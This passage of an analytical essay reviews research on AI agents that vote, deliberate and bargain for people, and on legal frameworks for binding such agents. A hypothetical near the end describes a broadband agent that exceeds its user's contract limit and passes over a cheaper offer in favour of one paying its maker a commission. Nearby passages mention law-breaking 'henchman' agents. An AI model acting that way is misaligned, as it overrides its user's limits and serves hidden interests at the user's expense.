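The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority somewhat more weight.

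The Habermas Machine also has to predict what people want, and the predicted vote contributed more to the popularity of its statements than any other part of the system. But the members see the result within minutes and can reject it. On Habermolt, agents write and rank the opinions, so a wrong prediction remains until a user notices it.

Tessler and colleagues discuss the difference in terms of a "trilemma" described by the political scientist James Fishkin, who argued that mass participation, political equality and careful deliberation are hard to combine. A referendum offers participation and equality, and a citizens' assembly offers equality and deliberation. An AI mediator could make deliberation cheaper to run, but everyone would still have to read and write. AI representatives remove that burden by deliberating in people's place, but if people form their preferences by deliberating,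 they lose a chance to do so. Habermolt's researchers say that their site cannot yet show whether users' views change when they read what their agents have agreed to.

Mediation has its own problems when groups are large. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that AI summaries tend to make people sound more united than they are. In Weinberg's hypothetical example, a state receives 15,000 comments on health care, and a summary turns a dispute between supporters of rural clinics and urban hospitals into agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". A member of a small group can see that a statement has left out her objection, but one of 15,000 commenters would need to know how the software had classified her comment and have some way to challenge it.

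### Whether the group reaches the same result

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a representative is faithful if the group reaches an outcome as good, in the participants' own eyes, as it would have reached with the person present. The paper compares the outcome's expected value to the participants in the two cases, using whichever of the decision procedures under consideration gives the largest gap. The larger that gap, the less faithful the representative. By this standard, an agent can phrase an objection to the factory's smoke quite differently from its principal, so long as the town's decision turns out equally good.

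They tested the idea on records of 1,662 deliberations, in which 2,290 people in groups of three to five had used an earlier version of the Habermas Machine's procedure. They trained language models on some of these records to write the criticisms that a participant would make of a draft statement. Then they replaced the criticisms from one participant, or from everyone in a group, with model-written ones and had the mediator write the final statement again. The results were about as good as with the real criticisms when the models had this training, but significantly worse when they didn't.

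In one deliberation, a participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model made the same point. The smaller one left out the participant's worry and wrote that it agreed with the draft, which it said captured "the nuances of the issue well".

The test was easier than full representation because participants had already written their own opinions on the question, and the models could work from these. Another model, not the participants, estimated how much each person would approve of the final statement. When the researchers replaced only one person's criticisms with a model's, the choice of model made little difference, because the mediator tended to ignore unusual criticisms. If the mediator ignores someone's views, a model would therefore seem to represent that person faithfully almost regardless of what it wrote.

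The same thing happens in an ordinary vote. If four of five residents vote to keep the smoke, the result is the same however the fifth resident's agent votes. A test of outcomes would not detect that agent's mistake unless it included closer votes.

Even a perfect score would show only that delegating had not reduced the person's influence on the outcome. The score does not measure whether they retained control, such as the ability to read, correct or withdraw what the agent wrote. Jarrett and colleagues developed their representatives to simulate deliberations and improve the procedures, and do not recommend using them as substitutes for people who are accountable for a decision.

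### Predicting how someone would vote

Votes are simpler to test, because researchers can compare an agent's choice with the person's own. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* does this with policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Models trained on some of the participants' choices predicted their other choices better than a rule that assumed each participant backed every policy of the candidate closest to their politics. That rule is easy to beat, but the comparison is relevant because elections make people choose between whole programmes. An agent could report to a government that a left-wing voter also likes one of the right's tax proposals.

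Agents seem to need this kind of personal information. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes agents that vote at company meetings, reviews research in which models given only people's demographic group sometimes produced caricatures. Models given more information about each individual were more accurate and less biased.

In a November 2026 test reported in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash which party people should vote for, rather than how they would vote. They used a survey of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. Respondents had placed themselves on 1-to-11 scales for taxes and spending, immigration and climate policy, and had rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. Gemini received only these answers and recommended a party for each person.

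Atkinson and Saproza judged the advice using experts' estimates of where the parties stood. They multiplied the distance between voter and party on each issue by the issue's importance and added up the results. For example, a voter at 9 on immigration who gives it an importance of 5 is 10 points from a party at 7 on that issue. By this measure, Gemini chose a party closer to the person than the one they had voted for in just over half of cases, the same party in about a third, and a more distant one in about 12%. People with little education or interest in politics gained the most.

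Gemini picked the closest party for just under 70% of people. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample, although the AfD was the closest party for only about 19% and only 15% had voted for it. It recommended the far-left Die Linke to under 2%, although that was the closest party for 5% by the experts' figures. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people closer to one of two other parties on the right. Atkinson and Saproza could not establish why the errors were skewed this way. The AfD may appear more often in the model's training data, or the model may place the parties differently from the experts.

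Three issues don't cover everyone's reasons for voting, so a party closer to a voter on those issues is not necessarily a better choice. Gemini only gave advice, which voters could have ignored. If an agent cast their votes, the same errors would affect how many seats each party won. If many people used the same model, the AfD would gain relative influence at the expense of its rivals' voters, even though most individual votes were reasonable.

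### Ballots for people who stay away

Predicting how a person would vote is much harder when the ballot has many options. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget, often choosing among dozens of projects. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) gave six language models descriptions of real voters and had the models fill in ballots for them. The voters came from three US presidential elections and a 2023 budgeting vote in the Swiss town of Aarau. On a measure that compares options two at a time, the models' ballots matched the voters' 84.5% of the time in the US elections, but only 5.7% of the time in Aarau. The models were also less consistent than people when the same choice appeared on a different type of ballot.

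In Aarau, the AI's overall results matched the voters' far better than its individual ballots did, especially under a rule called equal shares. The usual method funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Equal shares divides the budget equally among the voters and lets each person's share pay only for projects they supported. Under this and another proportional rule, the match between the AI's winning projects and the voters' averaged about 70%.

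The researchers then removed the ballots of people who seemed likely to abstain, such as those with little interest in politics, and let AI vote for them. This let some of the projects that had lost because of the lower turnout win again. It worked better for likely abstainers than for voters picked at random, and up to 50% better for the least engaged.

Equal shares is a very stable rule, and in Aarau 84% of the winning projects stayed the same even when 80% of voters were missing. An agent can therefore fill in a poor ballot and still get most of the winners right, so this result does not show that the AI knew what these people wanted. The person it votes for still loses if the project they cared about is one of the exceptions. The people treated as abstainers had all actually voted, and people who never vote may be harder to predict. A simpler prediction program slightly outperformed the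 AI models, which are now old, though newer models may do better.

An agent that watches someone vote many times might learn more about their preferences than one that reads a description. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, simulated a committee that makes 50 decisions in a row, with 14 members in a majority group and six in a minority. Some of the voting rules give more weight to members who have lost often, so that the minority sometimes wins. These rules work less well when people miss meetings, because the absent members' preferences are unknown. Shah and colleagues gave each absent member a delegate that estimated their priorities from their past votes. Influence then stayed about as evenly distributed as with full attendance until members missed more than half of the meetings, which left the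 delegates too few votes to learn from.

The simulation favoured the delegates because its members chose by weighing five features of each option, as the delegates assumed. Real committee members change their minds or vote for a friend's proposal. The voting rule matters too. When the committee chose the option with the most votes, the minority sometimes won because enough of the majority was absent. Accurate delegates would prevent those wins by voting for the absent members.

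### Giving a vote to someone better informed

People can also delegate a vote to someone who knows more about the subject, as in the liquid democracy Krier imagines. This can backfire even when everyone wants the same thing and picks a real expert. Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question. One is right 70% of the time and the other four are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another.

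| Who delegates to the expert | Expert's votes | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 of 5 | 71.7% |
| One person | 2 of 5 | 72.0% |
| Two or more | 3 or more of 5 | 70.0% |

A little delegation helps the group because it gives the best-informed person more weight. But if two people delegate to that expert, the expert decides alone, and what the others know no longer affects the decision.

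Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, prove that in groups of this kind with more than one non-expert, some delegation can always improve on having everyone vote. But in their laboratory experiment, participants delegated two to three times as often as they should have. Groups that could delegate did worse than simple majority voting in three of four comparisons, while groups whose members could abstain did at least as well as majority voting in all four.

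The differences in the laboratory were small and not statistically significant, since the methods usually gave the same answer. To study more cases where the answers differed, the researchers used the data to simulate many more group decisions. When delegation and majority voting disagreed, majority voting was right more than two thirds of the time. In a second experiment, people watched dots for one second and judged which way the dots were moving, without knowing exactly how accurate they or the experts were. People again delegated too much, and majority voting did best.

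Delegation may go better among people who know one another. In another study that Mooers and colleagues describe, members of such groups tended to choose delegates who knew more than they did, though the groups did not answer significantly more questions correctly. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) reviews theoretical work showing that delegation does at least as well as direct voting if no delegate collects too many votes, but can do worse if a few delegates collect most votes.

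AI representatives that each cast one person's vote would not collect votes in this way. However, the similar opinions on Habermolt and Gemini's lopsided recommendations suggest that agents running on the same model could make the same mistakes. The experiments apply best to questions with a right answer, such as whether a bridge is safe. On questions of values, such as how much smoke to accept, expertise helps less, and an agent has to know the person it represents.

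### Feeling in control

Even when delegation goes well, people may feel that they are losing control over decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) asked about 1,200 people in the UK to read descriptions of how a government handles taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. Some read that officials did the work, and others read that AI did routine parts of it and improved the service. A third set of descriptions added a drawback: that the government could no longer manage without AI, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

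Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.2 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale, but it also made people feel they had less control. Reading about the drawbacks had a much larger effect. Of those who read that the government had become dependent on AI, 81.6% felt a loss of control, compared with 45.4% of those who read about officials alone. The group that read about dependence also trusted the government less than the group that read about officials alone.

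The participants were reacting to AI that a government had chosen and that they could not switch off or replace. People who pick their own agents might feel differently. The descriptions also presented the drawbacks as facts, so the experiment shows how people respond to being told about a loss of control, not whether they would notice one themselves. After reading about a drawback, between 65.6% and 70.5% of participants wanted the government to use less AI, depending on which drawback they read about.

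## What fixed categories and rules do in democratic debate and in bargaining

Krier uses the example of an airline deciding whether to serve nuts to show how general rules treat very different cases alike. The staff cannot tell whether a passenger's allergy is life-threatening or a mild inconvenience, and if they made an exception for one passenger, they would soon hear from others who say they are allergic to perfume or sensitive to blue light. So the airline serves nuts on every flight. Krier argues that passengers' agents could negotiate something better.

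Krier also draws on *Seeing Like a State* (1998), in which the political scientist James C. Scott describes how central authorities rely on crude categories that miss local knowledge. Krier thinks agents could supply the missing detail. Noise limits, parking rules and peak electricity prices would then adjust within seconds to what residents wanted, and residents wouldn't have to wait years for a council vote. A sugar tax is also crude because it charges everyone who buys a soft drink, including people whose diet costs the health system nothing. Krier would instead have an insurer's agent offer a lower premium to customers who let their own agents discourage them from buying sugary food.

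A simulation in Krishnan and Imas's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* gives this view some experimental support. Customers looked for contractors through a platform that learned their priorities either from a standard form or from a description in their own words. They got better matches when an AI model read their descriptions. A form is good enough for someone who wants a television mounted on a wall, but it has no box for how a historic staircase should look after a repair. Most of the improvement came from interpreting the text, and the AI's follow-up questions added little.

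Fixed categories discard some information that matters, but rules also do things that better information about each case would not do.

### What a negotiation over nuts would need

The airline could rely on a negotiation only if passengers described their needs honestly. If there were no penalty for exaggerating, an agent for someone with a mild allergy would have good reason to call it life-threatening. Charging for a nut-free flight would discourage false claims, but the airline would then be measuring how much money its passengers have. Suppose leaving out the nuts costs the airline $60. A passenger who merely dislikes the smell might pay $80, while someone with a deadly allergy can afford only $30. An airline that went by these offers would remove the nuts for the first passenger but not for the second.

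A doctor's certificate would distinguish the two passengers better. But a certificate is a fixed category, and it is useful because doctors, passengers and airlines all understand it the same way. Agents could still help by sending the certificate with every booking, so that the airline could check it easily. The airline would then be applying a more precise rule rather than negotiating.

The rule would also give the passenger grounds for complaint. If the airline served nuts despite her certificate, she could show a regulator the certificate and the rule. If her agent had instead failed to reach a deal, she would find it hard to say what the airline had done wrong, because her agent might have offered too little or the airline's agent might have bargained well.

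Crude categories sometimes benefit people. Suppose three customers will cost their health insurer $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000 next year, and the insurer charges each of them the average, $2,000. The cheapest customer's agent offers to share data on her eating habits in return for a lower premium, and the insurer charges her $1,000. The premium for the other two rises to their average cost, $2,500, so the second customer now gains by sharing as well. The third ends up paying $3,000, although the insurer never forced anyone to reveal anything. Many people would call that fair if the third customer eats badly, which is the case Krier has in mind. If she is ill, she has lost the main benefit of being insured alongside healthier people. A rule against using such information would keep the premium the same for everyone, and she needs that rule more as agents make data easier to share.

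### Rules that neither side can reopen

Krier accepts that markets need predictable rules, since nobody would invest if property rights were always open to renegotiation. Investment can also depend on predictable rules about smaller matters, such as noise. Suppose a bakery is considering a $50,000 oven that it would run at night. Under a fixed noise limit, it knows whether it can use the oven. If residents' agents can change the price of noise every evening, they can wait until the bakery has installed the oven and then demand almost as much as it would lose by moving. A bakery that expects this may not buy the oven, even if the residents would have accepted a modest payment at the start.

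Krier suggests that agents could put a price on stability, so that some rules stay fixed by agreement while others, such as noise limits and parking rules, remain negotiable. The bakery might then pay for ten years' permission. This would protect the bakery only if another rule stopped the residents from reopening the agreement and made it binding on people who moved in later.

A rule that nobody can waive can also protect people from a better bargainer. If the law limits deposits to one month's rent, even the most skilled agent cannot get a landlord a deposit of three months' rent. The limit works like the stubborn delegate that Schelling recommended, but the tenant does not have to hire one, and every landlord already knows about it. The protection is incomplete because the landlord's agent can ask for a higher rent instead. Like the cap in the delegation model, the limit also rules out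 some good choices. A tenant with poor references cannot offer a second month's deposit, which might have persuaded a landlord to accept her.

### Rights that have to exist before bargaining starts

Two parties who bargain need to know what will happen if they fail to agree. In the dispute over the factory's smoke, a neighbour who refuses every offer gets clean air only if she already has a right to it. She and the factory could bargain over who should hold that right, but they would again need to know what happens if they disagree. In the end, either an existing law settles the matter or the stronger side gets its way. Agents cannot provide the initial assignment of rights that bargaining requires. Coase himself wrote that people cannot trade rights until the law has established who holds them.

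Krier agrees, and calls the choice of starting rights a constitutional one. Even when bargaining is free, this choice can affect whether the smoke continues as well as who pays. As before, suppose the smoke does $100 of damage and the factory could stop it for $60, but now the neighbour has only $50. If she holds the right, the factory stops the smoke, because that costs less than the $100 or more she would want for giving up the right. If the factory holds the right, she cannot afford the $60 cleanup, and the smoke continues.

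The endowment effect, people's tendency to demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, can have the same result as poverty. Suppose the factory would pay up to $60 to avoid cleaning. A neighbour with plenty of money might refuse to sell her clean air for less than $100, yet be willing to pay only $55 for it if she didn't already have it. Again, the smoke stops only if she starts with the right. An agent could remove the inconsistency by using one figure in both cases, but then its designer's choice of figure would decide what happens to the air. The smoke would stop no matter who held the right if the agent used $100, and continue either way if it used $55. Krier leaves open whether agents should correct for such quirks or represent them faithfully.

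Krier would start from the rights that courts have developed over centuries and change them through democratic politics. He admits that today's political systems are slow and captured by special interests, but he hopes that agents will improve them too.

### Why property comes in a few standard forms

People can put almost anything into a contract, but they cannot invent new kinds of property rights. Merrill and Smith (2000), in *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property*, find that apparently every modern legal system limits property rights to certain standard forms, such as outright ownership and the lease. Civil-law countries call this principle *numerus clausus*, Latin for "the number is closed", and common-law countries follow it without naming it.

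The explanation is that a property right binds everyone who later deals with the thing, while a contract mostly binds the people who sign it. Suppose the owner of a van sells a friend the permanent right to use it on Tuesdays. If the law treated this as a form of ownership, the friend could claim the van every Tuesday from whoever bought it next. Everyone buying a used van would then have to check for Tuesday rights. If a thousand buyers each spent $20 on checking, they would lose $20,000 in total because of arrangements they had no part in. Merrill and Smith use "measurement cost" to mean the cost of finding out what a right includes. They weigh it against "frustration costs", the losses of people whose plans do not fit any standard form.

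On this theory, AI agents could justify a more flexible system. If an agent could check a van's history for two cents, the thousand buyers would spend $20 in total, and the law could recognise more unusual rights. But the agents would need a register to check, and it would have to describe Tuesday rights in terms that every agent interpreted the same way, so standard forms would remain, though there might be more of them.

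The law already allows some gradual change. Chang and Smith (2015) report in *The Numerus Clausus Principle, Property Customs, and the Emergence of New Property Forms* that the principle is often stricter in civil codes than in practice, because courts in several jurisdictions have let local customs create new forms of property.

A detailed understanding of a problem can also lead to a simple rule. Smith (2012), in *Property as the Law of Things*, points out that someone with a sophisticated theory of traffic might still conclude that drivers should stop at every red light, even when the other road is empty. Smith explains property similarly, as a system of separate units that outsiders can deal with without knowing what happens inside them. A delivery robot can follow a rule against crossing a garden without any information about what the owner grows there. Merrill, in *Property as Modularity*,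 considers this an advance on the theory he and Smith developed together. In a paper on Coase, Merrill and Smith argue that applying Coase's method rigorously leads back to something like this traditional picture of property. They call this a paradox because Coase himself pictured property differently.

### Trading without money

Money is a common measure too, since it puts apples, chickens and toothbrushes on a single scale. Imas and Krishnan tested whether AI agents could trade without it. Each agent started with one good, wanted another, and could take one action per round. Barter is difficult because two traders rarely want each other's goods. If an apple farmer wants chickens but the chicken farmer wants a toothbrush, the apple farmer first has to find someone who will swap a toothbrush for apples. In a group of 12 agents with random wants, when one agent wants another's good, the chance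 that the other wants its good in return is about one in eleven.

Barter worked in very small groups, but its success rate fell below 50% once groups reached 8 to 12 agents. A central planner helped only slightly. Letting the agents issue IOUs did not help much either, and the IOUs never came to serve as money, although the same models could explain in conversation why money would be a good idea. When the researchers provided money and an exchange where agents could post bids and offers, the success rate was 100%.

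Imas and Krishnan introduced money and the exchange together, so the experiment does not show whether money or the exchange mattered more. Prices also stayed fixed in the run with eight agents, so those agents did not have to work out the right prices. People can sometimes solve the problem without money. Kidney-exchange programmes, for example, match patients with donors by a fixed procedure that uses standard medical categories such as blood type. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents need some common system for trading than that they need money in particular.

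Knowledge Problem's *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions* describes this experiment and also reports an 88% loss of welfare once everyone had an agent, but that figure comes from the separate simulation of customers looking for contractors. When every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests, and the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%. On these figures, customers got about 10 replies for every 48 they had received before, despite sending more requests. Adding prices, which let agents signal how strongly a customer wanted a match, recovered most of the loss.

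The exact figure would probably differ in a real market, where contractors could use agents to sort their requests. But the simulation supports the view that agents can be very useful to their first users and much less useful once everyone has one. It also supports both sides of the dispute over categories, because detailed descriptions improved the matches but the market still needed a crude common measure when it became crowded.

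Agents can also cause congestion by reasoning alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents chose between two roads. When all the agents received the same warning about what the others would do, average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes. They stayed on the crowded road because they expected others to move to the emptier one, although an agent that switched alone would have saved 69 minutes. The pattern lasted for 100 rounds. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people averaged 44.

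A rule that sent cars with even number plates down one road and cars with odd ones down the other could prevent such a jam. The distinction is arbitrary, which is normally a complaint against a rule, but it helps here because agents that reason in the same way have no other basis for making different choices.

### A scale that ends a voting cycle

Democratic debate also depends on shared categories, partly because they influence which options people see as similar. Suppose a town must choose between housing, a park and a market hall for an empty site, and its voters form three equal groups.

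- The housing group ranks housing first, then the park, then the market hall.
- The park group ranks the park first, then the market hall, then housing.
- The market group ranks the market hall first, then housing, then the park.

Two of the three groups prefer housing to the park, two prefer the park to the market hall, and two prefer the market hall to housing. Whatever the town chooses, a majority would rather have something else. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

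Now suppose everyone comes to see the decision as a question of public access. Housing is private, the market hall is open during trading hours, and the park is always open. People who judge the options on this scale like an option less the further it is from their favourite, so nobody ranks the market hall, the middle option, last. The housing group therefore comes to prefer the market hall to the park. The other two groups' rankings already fit the scale, so they do not change. The market hall now beats housing with the votes of the park and market groups, and beats the park with the votes of the housing and market groups.

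The town could instead discuss how crowded the site would be or how much income it would earn. A different option falls in the middle on each question, and the middle option wins.

| Subject of the debate | Order on the scale | Group that changes its ranking | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | Housing, market hall, park | Housing group | Market hall |
| Crowds | Housing, park, market hall | Market group | Park |
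| Income | Park, housing, market hall | Park group | Housing |

A shared scale ends the cycle, but whoever persuades the town to adopt it also decides the winner. Without a shared scale, if the council votes on two options at a time, the one it leaves until last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. The Schulze method that Habermolt uses would produce a three-way tie, because all the majorities are the same size, and the outcome would depend on how the site breaks ties.

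Bargaining between the groups' agents would not settle the matter either. Suppose a majority can also decide how to divide $90 among the groups. The housing and park groups agree to take $45 each. The market group then offers the park group $50 and keeps $40, so both gain. The housing group, now left with nothing, offers the market group $45 and keeps $45. This can go on forever, because two groups will always prefer some other division. Faster agents would only speed up the offers, but a rule that the town's first vote stands for five years would end the bargaining.

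When people debate in person, they can argue about which scale to use. If a councillor says the decision is about crowds, a resident can reply that it is about income. AI representatives could make that argument harder to have. The cycle would remain if they faithfully repeated their principals' original rankings. But if most of them ran on the same model, and that model tended to treat the site as a question of public access, they might all settle on the market hall without any resident having chosen that framing. The similar opinions on Habermolt suggest that agents can share a framing their users did not give them.

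### Laws tailored to each person

Some legal scholars have proposed that software could tailor the law to each individual. Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law*, accept this for some laws and reject it for others. The legal alcohol limit for drivers is too lenient for people who are strongly affected by alcohol and too strict for those who are hardly affected. A law against driving while dangerously impaired would fit its purpose better, but drivers would then depend on a police officer's opinion. Software that monitored how someone was driving could give each driver a precise limit that also served the law's purpose, and Endicott and Yeung don't object to this in principle.

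Endicott and Yeung do object when the law exists so that someone can make a decision and take responsibility for it. They argue that the state must leave people to manage certain parts of their own lives, and that officials must decide certain public matters for reasons they can explain. A person who makes a will is disposing of her property, rather than telling the state what she prefers. If software worked out that she was fond of her uncle and sent him a gift, he might be pleased, but she would have done nothing for him to thank her for. Endicott and Yeung also reject automated tribunals, even ones that predict perfectly what a human tribunal would decide. They would rather have a junior tribunal that sometimes disagreed with the senior one, because its members would listen to the arguments and base their judgment on them.

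The argument is less convincing for people who die without a will. The legal scholars Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz have proposed using personal data to estimate what such people would have wanted. Current law often passes their property to relatives in a fixed order, which they did not choose either. Endicott and Yeung's better objection is that inheritance law also has other purposes, such as providing for children, and these may conflict with the dead person's wishes.

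They defend a common voting age because it expresses the community's refusal to rank its members by the quality of their judgement. Some 16-year-olds are more mature than some 40-year-olds, and software might be able to tell which, but testing each person would end that equality even if the test were perfect. It would also give whoever designed the test a chance to exclude their opponents.

Endicott and Yeung mainly criticise states that would impose predicted choices on people. Someone who uses an agent has at least decided to use it. Endicott and Yeung don't object to software that drafts a will for a person to sign, change or ignore. An agent that signed the will for her would be a harder case. The less the person knew about what the agent would do, the less sense it would make to call the will her decision.

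Personal agents might even provide much of the benefit of personalised law while everyone remained subject to the same law. European consumer law requires sellers to disclose so much information that few buyers read it. In *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law*, Busch suggests that sellers disclose even more, in a standard format that software can read, so that each buyer's agent can pick out what matters to that buyer. The European Union is already moving in this direction with digital product passports, which will list information such as a product's materials and repair options and will become mandatory for various products between 2026 and 2030.

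Busch considers relaxing disclosure rules for people who use agents, since agents can find information for themselves. But buyers would then depend on how good their agents were, and many could not judge that. He prefers to give every agent the same facts. Personal advice would then rely on more standard categories than before, because an agent can compare two washing machines on repairability only if their makers describe it in the same terms.

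### Where the categories go

An agent that negotiates without written rules still has to sort cases. No agent can take in everything about a person or a street, so it works with a simplified picture, as markets and governments do. A price reduces a flat to one number, a census reduces a family to a few ticked boxes, and a language model reduces a vast amount of text to statistical patterns. Each leaves out different things, and these omissions can help some people and harm others.

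The grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago shows how this happens. In *Nature's Metropolis* (1991), the historian William Cronon describes how traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. The grades made a national market possible, but they also favoured the owners of the grain elevators, who bought grain from farmers and stored it. Suppose the top grade had to be at least 90% sound. An elevator owner could buy one load that was 98% sound at the top-grade price and an equal load that was 82% sound at the lower price, mix them, and sell all of it as top grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how such a technical system harmed them.

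Those farmers could at least find out what the grades were. When a language model sorts people or products, it may use categories that nobody has written down, and people may have no words for some of them. A tenant whose agent never shows her a certain kind of flat has no rule to object to. A developer can also change the categories without meaning to, as Google seems to have done when an update to Gemini changed which row of products the model favoured.

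Statistical models also tend to do worse on rare cases than on common ones, because developers train them to perform well on average. An official who sees an unusual case can stop and reconsider what the rule is for, whereas a model may apply its usual pattern with full confidence and give no sign that the case is unusual. Krier wants to protect a passenger with a rare and deadly allergy from a crude rule, but a model is more likely to misjudge her because her case is rare.

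People also judge by hidden categories. A loan officer may distrust applicants from a certain district without realising it, and nobody can test this by having the officer judge the same application a thousand times with only the address changed. Researchers can run that test on a model, and Allouah and colleagues did something similar when they shuffled the products in their imitation shop. So some of a model's biases may be easier to find than an official's. But finding them takes an organisation with money and access to the model, while anyone who can read a published rule can compare it with how the airline treated them.

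Agents therefore seem to move many categories into the model rather than remove them. People may gain outcome influence if the model's categories suit them better than the old ones did, but they lose retained control if they can no longer see or correct how the agent sorts their case.

### Agreeing on what counts as misconduct

People also need shared categories to hold one another to their promises. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast argue that social order depends on ordinary people punishing misconduct, for example by refusing to deal with someone who cheats. This discourages cheating only if enough people punish the same things, so the group needs a common source of judgements about what is acceptable. In small societies, that source may be gossip and discussion. Larger ones have courts and legislatures, whose judgements can change without causing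 confusion because everyone knows where to find them.

Suppose a supplier that earns $2,000 from each of ten retailers refuses to pay a court judgment of $15,000. If the retailers' agents each apply their own standard and only five stop buying, the supplier loses $10,000 and is better off not paying. If all ten follow the court's judgment and stop buying until the supplier pays, it stands to lose $20,000, so it pays. The agents have to be able to look up the judgment and treat it in the same way, but they do not have to be cleverer than in the first case.

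Courts have not ruled on many of the questions an agent might face. For example, an elected official might ask a retailer's agent to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. A retailers' association could prepare for such requests by publishing a standard against giving in to political pressure, with examples, and by letting agents submit unclear cases to a jury of people. The agents would then have a shared answer to an unforeseen question, and some of the categories they use would again be outside the model, in a standard that people could read and argue for changing.

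Whoever ran such an institution would have a good deal of power, like the person who chooses the scale in the town's debate. If AI companies picked the jury, they would still control the categories, so the retailers would have to decide how to choose its members, or, for matters that affect everyone, a democratic process would have to decide. The jury's mistakes would also do more harm than a single agent's. A supplier it misjudged could lose all ten customers at once instead of one, and would need a way to appeal.

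## Proposals to bind AI agents by rules

Rule-bounded agents have limits on their discretion that no principal can waive alone. A retailers' association, for example, would create such agents by setting a standard for its members' agents. In other proposals, the rules would come from criminal law, the payment system, a community's own constitution or the platform where agents meet.

The broadband customer's agent may pay up to $60 a month and sign for up to a year. Suppose it signs a two-year contract at $59 a month with a provider that pays the agent's maker a commission, although another provider offered an equally fast line for $49 on a one-year contract. The extra $10 a month comes to $240 over two years. Anyone who reads the contract can see that the agent broke the one-year limit, but the customer may never learn that it passed over a cheaper offer.

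### Law first, then the provider's terms, then the user

Krier compares the rules for agents to a set of Russian dolls. The outermost doll is the law, which forbids an agent to help with fraud or attack a hospital's computers, whatever its user wants. Within the law, each provider sets its own terms and may refuse requests it thinks would harm its brand. Within those terms, the agent works for its user, who should have complete control over the personal profile the agent builds. The state would be a "framework guarantor". It would enforce contracts and property rights and ban actions too dangerous to bargain over, such as creating a pandemic, but leave most other matters to negotiation.

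The agent went against its user's wishes by signing for two years. It may have broken no rule by ignoring the $49 offer, if the provider's terms let it favour partners and the law allows such terms. Krier expects customers to leave a provider like that, but this customer would first have to find out about the cheaper offer, and changing agents would not end the contract. Vouchers would help more people get an agent, but it would still follow its provider's terms. A law against undisclosed commissions would probably help this customer more than a wider choice of providers. Krier accepts that the law needs updating, for instance to divide responsibility among the companies behind an agent, but says little about which terms the law should forbid.

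### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes that the law place duties on AI agents themselves, and that developers build agents to fulfil those duties even when their principals tell them not to. The alternative is an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would do its principal too much harm. An agent could have legal duties without having legal rights, just as it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could do so and could detect that someone was about to commit murder with it.

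The case for binding AI agents by rules is strongest for agents that work for governments. If a prison warden in the United States punished a prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stopped his medicine, and the prisoner lost some of his sight, he could sue the warden, and the state would often pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, he might have nobody to sue. The federal law he would rely on applies only to persons, the state may be immune, and the medical staff may not be liable because the agent deceived them. A legislature could more simply make the state liable, but that would not prevent the injury. Officials who refuse unlawful orders also make it harder for a leader to seize power, and a government would lose that protection if it replaced them with AI agents that obey such orders.

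Law-following agents would therefore mainly protect citizens' relative influence against the state. They would also reduce their own users' outcome influence, since each legal constraint makes it harder for an agent to achieve its user's goals, and some users would prefer an agent willing to break the law for them. *Law-Following AI* suggests that people should have to show that an agent follows the law before using it in a high-stakes role, especially in government. In other roles, fines and lawsuits might be enough. The agents would not have to obey every minor law and could take some legal risks.

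A law-following agent might still have signed this expensive contract, since doing so is not a crime. It would refuse to lie about the commission if the lie amounted to fraud. If the law also required shopping agents to be loyal to their users, it would have to choose the $49 line. Such agents therefore protect customers only as well as the law does. A government that can change the law can also change which orders its agents refuse.

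### Whether agency law applies to software

In Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that nobody can design a complete legal framework for AI agents in advance. Ball would instead extend agency law, which judges have developed case by case over centuries. For example, a mover you hired might hit a car on the way to buy packing tape and a lottery ticket. Only the tape was for the job, so a court has to decide whether you are responsible.

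Ball would treat an AI agent as a tool and hold its user responsible for what it does, unless it "wildly violates" the scope of its job. The user's instructions and the user agreement would define that scope, perhaps along with the developer's instructions to the model. A new arbitration body could hear disputes, with appeals to the courts. An extra year of broadband goes against the customer's instructions, but an arbitrator might not consider it a wild violation, especially if the user agreement lets the agent choose the length of contracts. Even a customer with a good claim would rarely go to court over $240, so the chance of getting the money back depends largely on how cheap arbitration is.

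Desai and Riedl (2026) point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that sellers could never rely on an agent if its principal (the customer it acts for) could keep the good deals and cancel the bad ones. Agency law therefore binds principals to contracts that their agents had, or appeared to have, the authority to make.

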